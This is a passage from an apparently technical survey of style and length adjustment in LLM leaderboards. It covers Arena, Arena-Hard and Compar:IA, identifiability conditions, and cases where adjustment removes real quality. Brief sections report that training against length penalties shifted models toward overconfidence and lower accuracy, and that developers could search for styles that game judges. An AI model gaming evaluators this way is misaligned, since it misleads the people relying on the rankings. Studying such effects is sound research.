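The correlation also depends on how far apart the models are, as in MedArena. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of only 0.92 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena's English-language ranking for 20 leading models.

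### Style control on Arena-Hard

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark of 500 difficult prompts selected from 200,000 on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge gives one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, and compares each pair in both orders. Testing a model costs about $20.

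Arena-Hard's style adjustment uses Arena's four features, but measures headers, bold text and lists by their density in the answer instead of their number. Like Arena, it gives each feature one coefficient for all models. Arena-Hard compares every model with a single opponent, as AlpacaEval does.

This allowed a fairer test of agreement, because both rankings could be given the same kind of adjustment. Arena-Hard's raw ranking had a correlation of 0.949 with Arena's style-adjusted ranking for difficult English prompts. Adjusting Arena-Hard for style too raised the correlation to 0.986. For 20 models, that corresponds to reducing the typical error in a model's rank from about 1.8 places to 1.0. With neither ranking adjusted, the correlation was 0.967.

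These results are stronger evidence than agreement with raw votes, because the two adjusted rankings are meant to measure the same thing. But they can't rule out a mistake shared by both adjustments. If good answers tend to be long, both adjustments may remove some credit for real quality and still agree.

Li and colleagues also gave three models different instructions about style:

| Model | Score | Ordinary | More detail | More Markdown | No Markdown |
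|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Raw | 78.6 | 80.0 | 74.5 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Adjusted | 75.5 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Raw | 44.5 | 53.5 | 44.9 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Adjusted | 41.7 | 39.8 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Raw | 23.1 | 25.6 | 22.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Adjusted | 33.2 | 28.9 | 27.9 | 30.4 |

After adjustment, each model scored highest without any of the instructions. Li and colleagues conclude that the adjusted scores can't be gamed by changing length or Markdown. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one-sentence instructions to three models, since a developer could search during training for a style that scores better.

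The Markdown results also suggest that the adjustment may sometimes go too far. Extra Markdown barely changed Llama's raw score but lowered its adjusted score by almost 7 points. The instruction may have made the content worse while the formatting made up for it in the raw score, or the shared coefficients may have subtracted an advantage that Llama never gained from its formatting.

Telling the judge to ignore length is not enough. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reproduces Arena-Hard's criteria, which ask for concise answers, defined as "clear and not verbose or excessive". Even so, a request for more detail raised Llama's raw score by 9 points.

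Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, once with a reward for quality alone and once with an added bonus for shorter answers. The bonus applied only to answers that scored above average for quality. They tested both models on a later version of Arena-Hard that also includes creative writing. On difficult prompts, the quality-only model scored 21.0 and the model trained with the bonus scored 20.4 with about a quarter fewer tokens. On creative writing, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, 50.5 to 48.2, with about a third fewer tokens. The paper reports average length beside each score, so readers can weigh one against the other, but the token counts include the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, so they don't show how much shorter the answers became.

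### Comparing answers of matched length

Another approach avoids statistical correction by using a reference answer of similar length to the tested model's answer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 answer each AlpacaEval instruction five times, once in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. The judge then compares each answer from the tested model with the reference answer in the same band. This needs no assumption about how preference changes with length, although two answers in the same band can still differ considerably in length, such as 210 and 390 words.

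Hu and colleagues collected human judgements of GPT-4's answers under three instructions. The table shows how often each version won, in per cent:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, original reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Give detail | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
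| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

They conclude that length-controlled win rates are unreliable, because raw win rates are much closer to people's judgements against the original reference. But the answers in those comparisons had different lengths, and the length-controlled rate is a prediction for equal lengths, so people's judgements against the matched reference are a better standard. By that standard, the length-controlled rates are off by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, while the raw rates are off by 13.6, 9.8 and 11.3.

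Even this comparison is inexact, because matching gives the reference the length of the tested model's answer, while the regression predicts the result at the baseline's length. Still, the last row gives reason for caution about the regression, which attributes the whole benefit of the third instruction to length even though people preferred those answers in 59% of comparisons at matched length.

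Matching answers by length may leave a long-winded model unpenalized. If it writes 900 words on a simple question, the reference model may have to pad its own answer to the same length, and the judge would then compare two padded answers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a given length can change its quality.

They also used matching to study direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method of training models on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO lengthened the answers of three Tülu 2 models and raised the models' win rates. The largest model's win rate rose from 7.3% to 15.7%, or from 10.9% to 17.9% with matched references. Measured in log-odds, between 53% and 67% of the improvement remained after matching, depending on the model. DPO therefore seems to have improved the answers as well as lengthening them.

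### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues also suggest why longer answers win. They treat the quality a judge perceives as the sum of two parts. *Desirability* covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the answer contains that the instruction doesn't already determine.

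To test the first part, they changed GPT-4's answers while keeping information mass roughly constant. Illogical, biased, inconsistent and toxic answers all won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. So did answers that repeated the original text three times, which tripled the length without adding information. To test the second part, they asked for concise or detailed answers but not for any change in desirability. Detailed answers won most often and concise ones least.

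The repeated answers are good evidence that the judge doesn't simply count words. If it mostly rewards information, some of its preference for length is reasonable, and removing the whole length effect may discard something readers value. But entropy measures how much is new in an answer, not how much is useful, so an irrelevant fact can raise it as much as a relevant one. The experiments show that both parts affect the win rate, but not that quality is a simple sum of the two, which Hu and colleagues assume, or that a request for detail leaves correctness and relevance unchanged.

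### When optimisation moves to another bias

Similar problems arise when developers use a reward model, which learns from human or LLM preferences to score answers during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for every token. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had neither effect.

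Suppressing one habit that the reward model favours can push training towards another, an effect called reward bias substitution. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty may train a model to hedge less. A survey of 30 works on correcting such biases found that none had reported enough to rule out such a shift. Length-controlled AlpacaEval tests the trained model's own answers, so it can detect a fall in overall performance, but it doesn't measure whether the model has become more confident or more flattering.

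The experiment used a stronger incentive than a leaderboard adjustment does, because a penalty rewards short answers, whereas an accurate adjustment only removes the advantage of long ones. But habits that the adjustment doesn't cover would still raise a model's score, so a leaderboard's operators need to track those too.

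## What the data must contain to separate style from model

An adjusted ranking depends on its style coefficients, and some sets of votes can't determine them. If one model always writes long answers and another always writes short ones, length and ability explain the votes between them equally well. Fitting software usually returns a coefficient anyway, so the analyst has to check whether the data contain enough information to support it.

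### Three models that never vary

In a hypothetical example, model A always answers in 600 tokens, model B in 400 and model C in 200. Voters prefer A to B by 1.5 to 1, A to C by 3 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1. Without a length adjustment, the ratings are 1191 for A, 1120 for B and 1000 for C.

Another column gives the plain difference in length, in hundreds of tokens. C needs no column because its strength is zero by convention.

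| Battle | A | B | Length contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| B against C | 0 | +1 | 2 |
| A against C | +1 | 0 | 4 |

In every row, the length contrast equals four times the A column plus twice the B column. The length column therefore contains nothing new. Whatever coefficient c we choose for length, we can subtract 4c from A's strength and 2c from B's and get the same predictions as before:

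| Length coefficient, per 100 tokens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1191 | 1120 | 1000 |
| 0.1 | 1121 | 1086 | 1000 |
| 0.2 | 1052 | 1051 | 1000 |
| 0.3 | 982 | 1016 | 1000 |

All four rows predict that A beats B 60% of the time, although A ranks first in one row and last in another. A million more votes of the same kind would fit all four equally well.

### The rank condition

Yan gives a condition that rules this out. The rank of a set of columns is the number left after we discard, one at a time, any column that is a weighted sum of the remaining ones. If the fit has n free strengths and p style features, the identity and style columns together must have rank n + p, which means that no column is redundant. The example has two free strengths and one feature, so it needs rank 3, but its rank is only 2.

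Yan also explains the condition in terms of regression. The regression uses the identity columns to predict the style contrast as closely as possible. The style coefficient comes entirely from the remainder, so the votes can't determine the coefficient if there is no remainder. With several style features, every weighted combination of them must leave a remainder.

Dong, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates*, prove that a condition of this kind is both necessary and sufficient. Their condition has three parts. A chain of battles must connect all the models, no style feature may be a combination of the other features, and no combination of features may be reproducible from the models' identities. The example with three constant-length models fails only the last part.

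### Letting one length vary

Suppose B sometimes writes 600 tokens, and A wins exactly half of its battles against these longer answers. The new row has +1 for A, −1 for B and a length contrast of 0. Under the old rule, the length contrast would have been 4 − 2 = 2, so the length column is no longer redundant.

A's log-odds of beating B are 0 when their answers are equally long and 0.405 when A's answer is 200 tokens longer, so the length coefficient is 0.203 per 100 tokens. Adjusting for length gives A and B the same rating of 1050, with C at 1000. If A had also won 60% of the new, equal-length battles, the coefficient would have been zero and the raw ratings would not have changed.

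The data now determine C's rating relative to the other two, even though C's answers still never vary in length. The fit estimates the effect of length from B's variation and applies it to all three models. It also assumes that B's longer answers differ from its shorter ones only in length, but they may also be better.

An analyst can measure how much variation remains before looking at any votes, by regressing each style contrast on the identity columns. For one standardised feature and fairly even matches, the standard error of the style coefficient is roughly

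2 / √(number of battles × share of the contrast's variance left over)

With 1,000 battles, the standard error of the length coefficient is 0.09 if half the variance in length difference remains after accounting for which models are competing. If only 5% remains, the standard error is 0.28, which is larger than Arena's length coefficient of 0.249. An error of 0.28 would move the rating of a model whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its opponents' by 49 points, and would move the ratings of all other models with longer answers in the same direction.

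Leaving out the model identity columns would make the style coefficients look more precise, but they would then include differences between models. Zilinskas and colleagues fitted the Compar:IA votes both ways. A one-standard-deviation lead in average sentence length was associated with 23.7% higher odds of winning when the fit omitted model identities, and 2.3% higher odds when it included them. The figure for bold text fell from 29.1% to 11.0%. Most of the apparent preference for long sentences arose because the models that write them also win more often.

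### Variation that comes from the formula

Data can easily satisfy the rank condition without being useful. Arena divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths. For the three constant-length models, this gives contrasts of 0.2 for A against B, 0.333 for B against C and 0.5 for A against C. The first two add up to 0.533 rather than 0.5, so the length column is no longer an exact combination of the identity columns. The rank is 3, and the software can calculate a single best coefficient.

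But no model's length has varied. The length coefficient now depends on whether A's odds against C equal A's odds against B multiplied by B's odds against C. In the invented votes they do, so the estimate is exactly zero, whether or not voters care about length. If A had won 74.4% of its battles against C instead of 75%, the estimate would have been 0.286 per standard deviation, assuming a standard deviation of 0.30. Any small departure from the Bradley-Terry model would show up as an effect of length.

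The problem is visible in the leftover variation, which is less than 0.1% of the total in this example. Yan's large-sample results therefore require the leftover variation per battle to stay above some fixed positive amount as the data grow, which is a stronger condition than full rank. With several features, this condition applies to the combination with the least leftover variation. The analyst can measure that variation by calculating the smallest eigenvalue of the leftover contrasts' covariance matrix.

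Dong and colleagues describe the same information geometrically, as the sum of a feature's contrasts around a triangle of models (A over B, B over C and C over A). If the feature never varies within a model and the contrasts are plain differences, the sum is always zero. A non-zero sum lets the votes separate the feature from the models. Two battles between the same pair of models with different contrasts provide this information more directly, because only the style differs.

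### Penalties and priors choose an answer

Many fitting programs add a small penalty on large values by default. The penalty always produces a single answer, but it doesn't supply the missing information. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSCAR* that the penalty then selects among the fits that the data can't distinguish.

A penalty can make the ranking depend on an arbitrary choice of units. In the example of the three constant-length models, with plain differences in length, an analyst might add a very small penalty on the squares of the strengths and the length coefficient. If the analyst counts length in hundreds of tokens, the fitted coefficient is 0.24 per 100 tokens and B is 14 points ahead of A. If the analyst counts in thousands, the coefficient is 0.02 per 100 tokens and A is 63 points ahead of B. Standardising the length column would remove the dependence on units, but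 the penalty would still determine the ranking.

Bayesian methods have the same difficulty, because a prior distribution acts much like a penalty. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that when a bias is tied to the item itself, the "correction" reflects the prior's assumption rather than a measurement of the judge. Position bias is an exception, because the same two answers can appear in either order. An analyst can check whether the data or the penalty determines a coefficient by making the penalty ten times weaker, then ten times stronger, and seeing whether the adjusted ranking changes.

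### Giving style all the credit it can take

Some features, such as the number of parameters, never vary within a model. To include one in a ranking, the analyst has to add a rule for dividing each model's strength between that feature and everything else about the model. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2022) adds such a rule in its Covariate-Assisted Ranking Estimation (CARE) model, which splits each item's total strength into a part explained by its features and a remainder called the intrinsic score. The intrinsic scores must add up to zero and be uncorrelated with every feature.

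Dong and colleagues show that this rule changes neither the predictions nor the fit to the data. An analyst can get the same result by fitting the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and then regressing the raw strengths on the features. Each slope is that feature's coefficient, and the residuals are the leftover scores.

For the three models with constant lengths, the regression gives a slope of 0.275 per 100 tokens. B now ranks first, 25 points ahead of A and C, which tie. This is one of the equally good fits from before, and the rule selects it by attributing as much of the difference between models to length as a straight line allows. If the developers of stronger models also train them to write more, the rule attributes the effect of their strength to length.

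A different rule shares the credit differently. Fan, Hou and Yu (2024), in *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores*, assume that the features fully explain most items, so that only a few have a leftover score. With n items and d features, at most k items can have one, where 2k + d + 1 ≤ n. Consider five models with typical lengths of 100 to 500 tokens:

| Typical length | Raw strength | Leftover, uncorrelated with length | Leftover, mostly zero |
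|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Under the first rule, the most verbose model leads the runner-up by 17 rating points. Under the second, it leads by 87 points and the other four models tie. No vote could show which rule is right, because both reproduce the raw strengths exactly.

Either rule can help describe which items do better than their features would suggest, but neither shows what would happen if a model changed its style. Arena's adjustment can avoid such a rule for length and formatting because these vary from one answer to the next.

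### Overlap in style

Even when the rank is full, the best-fitting coefficient may be infinite. Suppose the two answers differ in headers in only 12 battles, and the answer with more headers wins all 12. Raising the header coefficient always improves the fit, just as raising the strength of an unbeaten model does. Dong and colleagues extend Ford's condition to cover this case. Their condition requires that, for every set of strengths and coefficients other than all zeros, the side with the lower predicted score won at least one battle.

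The usual symptom is a very large coefficient with an even larger standard error, although a penalty can hide both. An analyst can check for the problem by counting wins and losses among the battles in which the feature differs. Length rarely causes trouble because it differs in nearly every battle, but citations, code blocks or an uncommon tone might.

Even when the length coefficient is finite, estimating a model's rating at equal length can require extrapolating far from its data. In the first stage of RSI Arena, one agent-trained chatbot's median answer length was 61 tokens. Against a 500-token answer, its relative length contrast is −0.78, or 2.6 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.30. If such a model never writes answers close to its opponents' usual length, its rating at equal length depends on other models' coefficients and on the assumed shape of the length effect.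 In this example, an error of 0.05 in the length coefficient would change the adjusted comparison by about 23 points.

For each model, the analyst should therefore check what share of battles have a contrast close to zero or opposite in sign from usual. If that share is tiny, the adjusted rating will probably change when the analyst replaces the relative contrast with a plain or capped one. A leaderboard could mark such ratings as extrapolations.

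### Features that move together

If two features, such as headers and bold text, always rose and fell together, the votes could determine only their combined effect. If they nearly always do, their separate coefficients can be estimated, but only imprecisely. For two features, a correlation of r multiplies each coefficient's standard error by 1/√(1 − r²), which is 1.7 for a correlation of 0.8 and 3.2 for 0.95. Here r is the correlation between the parts of the two features that the identity columns can't explain, which may differ from the correlation between the raw contrasts.

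Zilinskas and colleagues estimated five formatting features one at a time and then together. The table shows the change in the odds of winning for one standard deviation of each contrast, with model identities in every fit:

| Feature | Alone | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% |

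For an answer one standard deviation ahead on all five features, multiplying the separate estimates would give 2.07 times the odds of winning, while the joint fit gives 1.44. An analyst who estimated each feature separately and then subtracted all five effects would remove the shared part several times.

A feature that overlaps with length can even get a coefficient with the wrong sign. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety of vocabulary in two ways. The first, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, falls automatically as a text gets longer. Its coefficient was equivalent to 26.3% lower odds, which seems to suggest that people dislike variety. The second, the same ratio calculated within a moving 50-token window, is almost unrelated to length and was associated with 16.8% higher odds.

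The main symptom of strongly correlated features is that coefficients change sharply when another feature is added to the fit. A simple check is to drop one feature at a time and compare the adjusted ratings as well as the coefficients, because the ratings may hardly change even when the coefficients do.

With hundreds of automatically measured features, full rank may not be achievable. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) handles this by assuming that only some of the features affect the outcome. Like the rules for sharing credit, this assumption substitutes for information missing from the votes.

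### Five tones that sum to zero

The five tones in Arena's *Sentiment Control* are a case of exact redundancy, because every answer has exactly one of them. If A's tone is positive and B's is neutral, the contrasts are:

| Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The row adds up to zero, as does the row for every other battle, so adding 5 to all five coefficients would not change any prediction. The five columns have a rank of at most 4. The usual solution is to leave one tone out as a reference, just as one model's strength is fixed at zero.

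This redundancy doesn't affect the ranking, because adding the same amount to every tone's coefficient leaves the total style term unchanged, and the models' strengths don't have to shift to compensate. With constant lengths, every change in the coefficient changed the strengths. When software reports a redundant column, the analyst needs to find out whether it duplicates other style columns or the models' identities, because only the second makes the ranking arbitrary.

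Five categories also work better than a single score from 1 to 5. A single score with one coefficient would only work if each step towards a positive tone helped by the same amount. In Arena's raw win rates, however, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, partly, it seems, because some visitors had asked to be insulted.

### The shape of the effect

Zilinskas and colleagues fitted shorter and longer answers separately, split at the median length, and measured length as the plain difference between the two answers. One standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among the shorter answers and 6.3% among the longer ones. Measuring the difference relative to the answers' length would account for some of this gap.

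An analyst can check the shape of the length effect by dividing the length contrast into bands, such as 0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4, and giving each band its own column. Each column contains +1 if A's answer is longer by an amount in that band, −1 if B's is, and 0 otherwise. If one coefficient on the original contrast is adequate, the bands' coefficients should rise in a roughly straight line. The bands can't reveal a preference for medium-length answers, and detecting that requires the squared-length term.

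The effect of one feature might also depend on another. For example, bold text might help more in an answer with headings. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by multiplying each pair of formatting contrasts and adding the ten products to the model. None was significant after correction for multiple tests, so they kept the simpler model.

However, this test could hardly have found such an effect. When one answer has both more bold text and more headers, the two contrasts have the same sign, so their product is positive whether that answer is A or B. The extra column therefore breaks the sign rule and favours whichever answer is listed as A. If the answers are placed at random, its coefficient should be close to zero even if the combination matters a great deal. A better test would multiply the two features within each answer and then take the difference between the answers.

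### One coefficient for everyone

Arena's fit gives each feature the same effect for all voters, prompts and models, but in the Compar:IA votes, effects appeared to vary with conversation length and type of request. One standard deviation of extra bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning after a single question, but only 7.4% higher odds in longer conversations. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds for coding requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing requests, though their overall effect was close to zero.

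These differences may not be causal, because visitors choose whether to continue a conversation. Zilinskas and colleagues also sorted prompts into tasks using keyword rules they hadn't validated. But a shared coefficient can give the wrong adjustment whatever causes the differences. For bold text, they found an effect of 63.7% (86 rating points) on questions about politics and government, and 22.3% (35 points) across all topics. If a model uses bold text heavily on political questions, adjusting by the overall figure would leave 51 points of its advantage there.

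The errors may partly cancel if every model formats each kind of prompt in a similar way. They won't cancel for a model that adds formatting only where voters like it, because the adjustment would leave it with part of the advantage it gets from formatting. If a model uses the same amount of formatting everywhere, the adjustment would subtract too much on some prompts and too little on others.

The effect may also depend on the models. On Compar:IA, lists were associated with 13.8% higher odds of winning in battles between low-rated models, but 5.4% lower odds in battles between top-rated ones. The difference is only suggestive, because Zilinskas and colleagues give no intervals for these figures and sorted the models using the same votes. If the difference is real, a shared coefficient would adjust in the wrong direction at the top of the ranking, where most people look.

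To check the assumption, analysts can let the coefficient differ between groups and see whether the ratings change by more than their intervals. But each new coefficient needs its own leftover variation. Liu and colleagues give every LLM judge a separate coefficient for favouring models from its own family, and show how that variation can be missing. Suppose there are two families, each with one chatbot and one judge, and each judge picks each chatbot half the time. The chatbots may be equally good and the judges unbiased. Or the first chatbot may be one unit stronger, with both judges biased towards the second by exactly enough to cancel that lead. Without bias, the first chatbot would win 50% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, but the observed votes are identical. Adding a judge from a third family would distinguish the two cases.

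### Independent votes

Yan's results, like most theory for these models, assume that battle outcomes are independent once we know the models and their styles. Several judgements of the same prompt, or several votes by the same person, break this assumption and make ordinary confidence intervals too narrow.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect in simulations in which five judges assessed the same pair of answers to each prompt. The 95% confidence intervals that treated the judgements as independent contained the true win probability only 83 to 84% of the time, roughly what would happen if the real standard errors were 1.4 times as large as the reported ones. Intervals that treated each prompt as a cluster contained the true value 94 to 95% of the time.

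Clustering can't correct a fit that leaves out a relevant bias. When the fit omitted position, length and family effects, even the clustered intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time in the smallest samples and 36% in the largest. More data made the intervals narrower without moving them towards the true value.

The best check is to compare ordinary confidence intervals with intervals clustered by voter and by prompt. The Compar:IA release has no voter identifiers, so nobody outside the project can cluster by voter. Zilinskas and colleagues resampled whole weeks instead, which widened the interval for bold text from 16.0–22.4% to 15.2–23.6%. This allows for changes over time, but a user who votes in many different weeks would still count as many independent people.

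### Why adjustment stretches the scale

Adding a style column can spread the ratings out even if every model has the same average style. Suppose A is one unit stronger than B on the log-odds scale, the style coefficient is 2, and the style contrast is +1 in half their battles and −1 in the other half, so neither model has a stylistic advantage overall.

When the contrast is +1, A's log-odds are 1 + 2 = 3, so A wins 95.3% of the time. When the contrast is −1, A's log-odds are 1 − 2 = −1, so A wins 26.9% of the time. A therefore wins 61.1% of its battles against B. A fit without the style column converts this into log-odds of 0.45, or a lead of 78 rating points. A fit with the style column recovers the full gap of 1, or 174 points.

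The ratings spread out because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat near the ends. Style raises A's chance of winning only a little in the half of battles where it favors A, because the curve flattens towards 100%, but lowers it by more in the other half, where the curve is steeper. A's average win rate is therefore closer to 50% than it would be with equal styles. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility, and it would occur even with unlimited data.

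Liu and colleagues derive a simple formula for models of nearly equal strength. If a balanced influence adds or subtracts β from the log-odds, leaving it out multiplies the gap between the models by

1 − tanh²(β / 2)

With β = 2, this is 0.42, close to the 0.45 in the example. For the baseball teams' home advantage of 0.302, it is 0.978, which matches the 2 or 3% growth in the teams' strengths after adjustment. If the length contrast on Arena were always one standard deviation in either direction, a coefficient of 0.249 would give 0.985, and a 63-point gap between first and tenth place would grow by only about one point. The stretch matters more where style has a stronger effect.

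Position bias is often large for LLM judges, some of which strongly prefer whichever answer comes first. Liu and colleagues estimated each judge's sensitivity, or how strongly its choices respond to differences in quality. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, leaving position out of the fit reduces its apparent sensitivity to about 36% of the true value, even if each answer comes first equally often. In their test on new questions, including position raised the estimate for the judge Llama-4-Scout from 0.36 to 0.67. Across 15 judges, the logarithms of the observed and predicted reductions had a correlation of 0.99.

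The change in the gap between two models' ratings after adjustment is therefore a poor measure of how much style helped or hurt either of them. Both fits may use 400 points for tenfold odds, but the unadjusted fit refers to odds averaged over the styles that occurred, and the adjusted fit refers to odds at equal style. To get comparable figures, the analyst can use the adjusted fit to predict every battle twice, once with its actual style and once with the contrasts set to zero, and compare the average win rates. In the example, A's win rate would rise from 61.1% to 73.1%.

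The stretch is larger for models whose style varies more, so it can also change the ranking. Suppose D is as strong as A but always matches B's style. D will beat B 73.1% of the time, for a raw lead of 174 points, 96 more than A's. The adjusted ranking will put A and D level, even though their average styles are the same.

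## When adjustment removes real differences in quality

If the votes satisfy the rank condition, the style coefficient is unique, but it may not measure the effect of style. If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, voters who care only about quality will still choose long answers more often, and the fit will count those votes as an effect of length. The adjustment then subtracts too many points from models that write long answers.

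### The no-hidden-quality assumption

An adjusted ranking is correct only if the style of a model's answers is unrelated to any differences in their quality that the fit leaves out. Better models can still write longer answers on average, because each model's estimated strength includes whatever all its answers have in common. But the assumption fails if a model writes 600 tokens when it finds a complete solution and 300 when it finds half of one.

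Both answers in a battle respond to the same prompt, so a hard prompt doesn't distort the adjustment if it lengthens and worsens both equally. The adjustment can remove a real difference in quality when a model's answer is both longer and better than usual relative to its opponent's.

Choosing the models at random doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds. When LMSYS introduced style adjustment, it acknowledged that length might be correlated with substance in ways its analysis didn't account for.

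### Two explanations for the same votes

Suppose the quality of an answer is

Q + k × (L − M)

where L is the answer's length, M is the model's mean length and Q is the model's average quality. The number k is how much better a model's answers are, on average, when they are one unit longer. Suppose voters also add d × L for length alone. The total value they perceive is then

Q + k × (L − M) + d × L = (Q − k × M) + (k + d) × L

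The fit has one constant for each model and one slope for length. If the effect of length alone is d and a model's average quality is Q, the fit therefore estimates a style coefficient of k + d and an adjusted strength of Q − kM for that model.

If two models' answers have the same mean length, the error is the same for both, so the gap between the models is correct. Otherwise, a positive k favours the model with shorter answers on average, because its answers are better than usual when they are as long as its opponent's.

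Now let A's mean length be one unit more than B's. The table gives two explanations for one set of votes, with rating points in brackets:

| | Length accompanies quality | Length only sways voters |
|---|---|---|
| Link with quality (k) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Taste for length alone (d) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| True gap, A minus B | 0.3 (52) | −0.1 (−17) |
| Raw gap | 0.4 (69) | 0.4 (69) |
| Style coefficient | 0.5 (87) | 0.5 (87) |
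| Adjusted gap | −0.1 (−17) | −0.1 (−17) |

The adjustment ranks B above A in both cases, which is wrong in the first, where A is better, and right in the second, where B is better.

Under both explanations, A wins 60% of the battles in which its answer is one unit longer than B's and 47.5% of those in which the answers are equally long. The probabilities also match for every other difference in length, so no number of votes could show which explanation is true. (The raw gap is approximate, because variation in length pulls the raw ratings slightly together.)

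In the first case, voters reward A's extra length with only 17 points, but the adjustment subtracts 87 because it applies the relation between length and votes within each model to the difference between models. It would subtract the same 87 points if A's extra length were pure padding.

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* includes a more general formula for linear regression, which applies approximately here. As *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) shows, the bias in an adjusted coefficient depends on how the leftover part of a feature varies with the hidden trait:

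k = covariance of leftover length and hidden quality / variance of leftover length

Leftover length is the part of length that the models' identities don't predict. Suppose half its variance comes from useful material, worth 0.8 per unit of length, and half from worthless padding. The fit can't distinguish the two, so it gives both the same average value, and k is 0.4.

The choice between these explanations can matter a great deal. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. In their own fits to the site's votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.98 between a model's average formatting and its change in rating after adjustment for formatting. This confirms that the adjustment penalises heavy formatting, as intended. They conclude that the data can't show how much of what the adjustment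 removes is bias rather than quality.

### When adjustment removes too little

Length and quality can also be negatively correlated. A model that can prove a theorem may do so in ten lines, while one that can't may try three approaches and hedge about each. Hard prompts can produce the same correlation if they make one model ramble and fall further behind its opponent.

Suppose d is 0.5 and k is −0.3, and A's mean length is again one unit more than B's. The fitted coefficient is 0.2, because voters' taste for length and their dislike of rambling answers partly cancel. If B is better by 0.1, the raw gap is 0.4 in A's favour, and the adjustment reduces it to 0.2. A is then still 35 points ahead of B, when it should be 17 points behind.

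If k were −0.7, the coefficient would be −0.2 and the adjustment would increase A's lead. Voters may therefore care about length even when the coefficient is small or negative.

### Reasoning, refusals, code and medical advice

Step-by-step reasoning is the obvious candidate for a positive k. The time a model takes to reason may also be linked to quality. Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, which makes users wait longer while the model reasons. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easier ones.

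The two versions of Claude Opus 4 both ranked sixth before adjustment. After adjustment for length, formatting and loading time, the thinking version fell to eighth and the ordinary version rose to third. Some of this change may be justified, if people reward a long wait for its own sake. But coding and reasoning made up only about 16% of the prompts, so the same correction would remove more of the real differences in quality from a leaderboard for difficult problems.

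Refusals also create a positive k. They are short, and they usually lose because they leave the visitor without an answer. In an invented example, all models are equally strong and voters don't care about length. In 98% of battles, one answer has 600 tokens, the other has 400, and each wins half the time. In the remaining 2%, one model refuses in 50 tokens, while the other answers in 500 and wins 90% of the time.

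With the relative contrast, the fitted length coefficient is 0.11 per standard deviation, nearly half of Arena's 2024 figure. A model that typically writes one standard deviation more than its opponents would lose 20 points because other models sometimes refuse.

Other failures can have the same effect. One of the models in RSI Arena often reasoned until it reached its output limit. In 8.6% of its answers, Huang and colleagues had to cut off the reasoning and ask for a final answer, which left people with short or forced replies. In the first stage of their experiment, the longer answer won 57% of decisive votes when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of the much shorter answers probably lost because something had gone wrong.

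LMSYS suggested that words associated with refusals could be another style feature. Adding this feature would stop refusals from inflating the length coefficient, but the ranking would then compare models as if none ever refused. An analyst who wants needless refusals to count against a model can estimate the style coefficients without the battles that contain such refusals, then hold those coefficients fixed while fitting model strengths to all the votes.

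Code blocks often contain exactly what the visitor asked for. On Compar:IA, they helped on coding requests and helped more on translation requests, where an increase of one standard deviation in code blocks went with 23.2% higher odds of winning (36 points), perhaps because a block makes the translated text easy to copy. Subtracting these effects would penalise a model for supplying working code in a usable form. The penalty would be small in a fit to all prompts, where the coefficient is close to zero, but larger on a coding leaderboard with its own coefficients.

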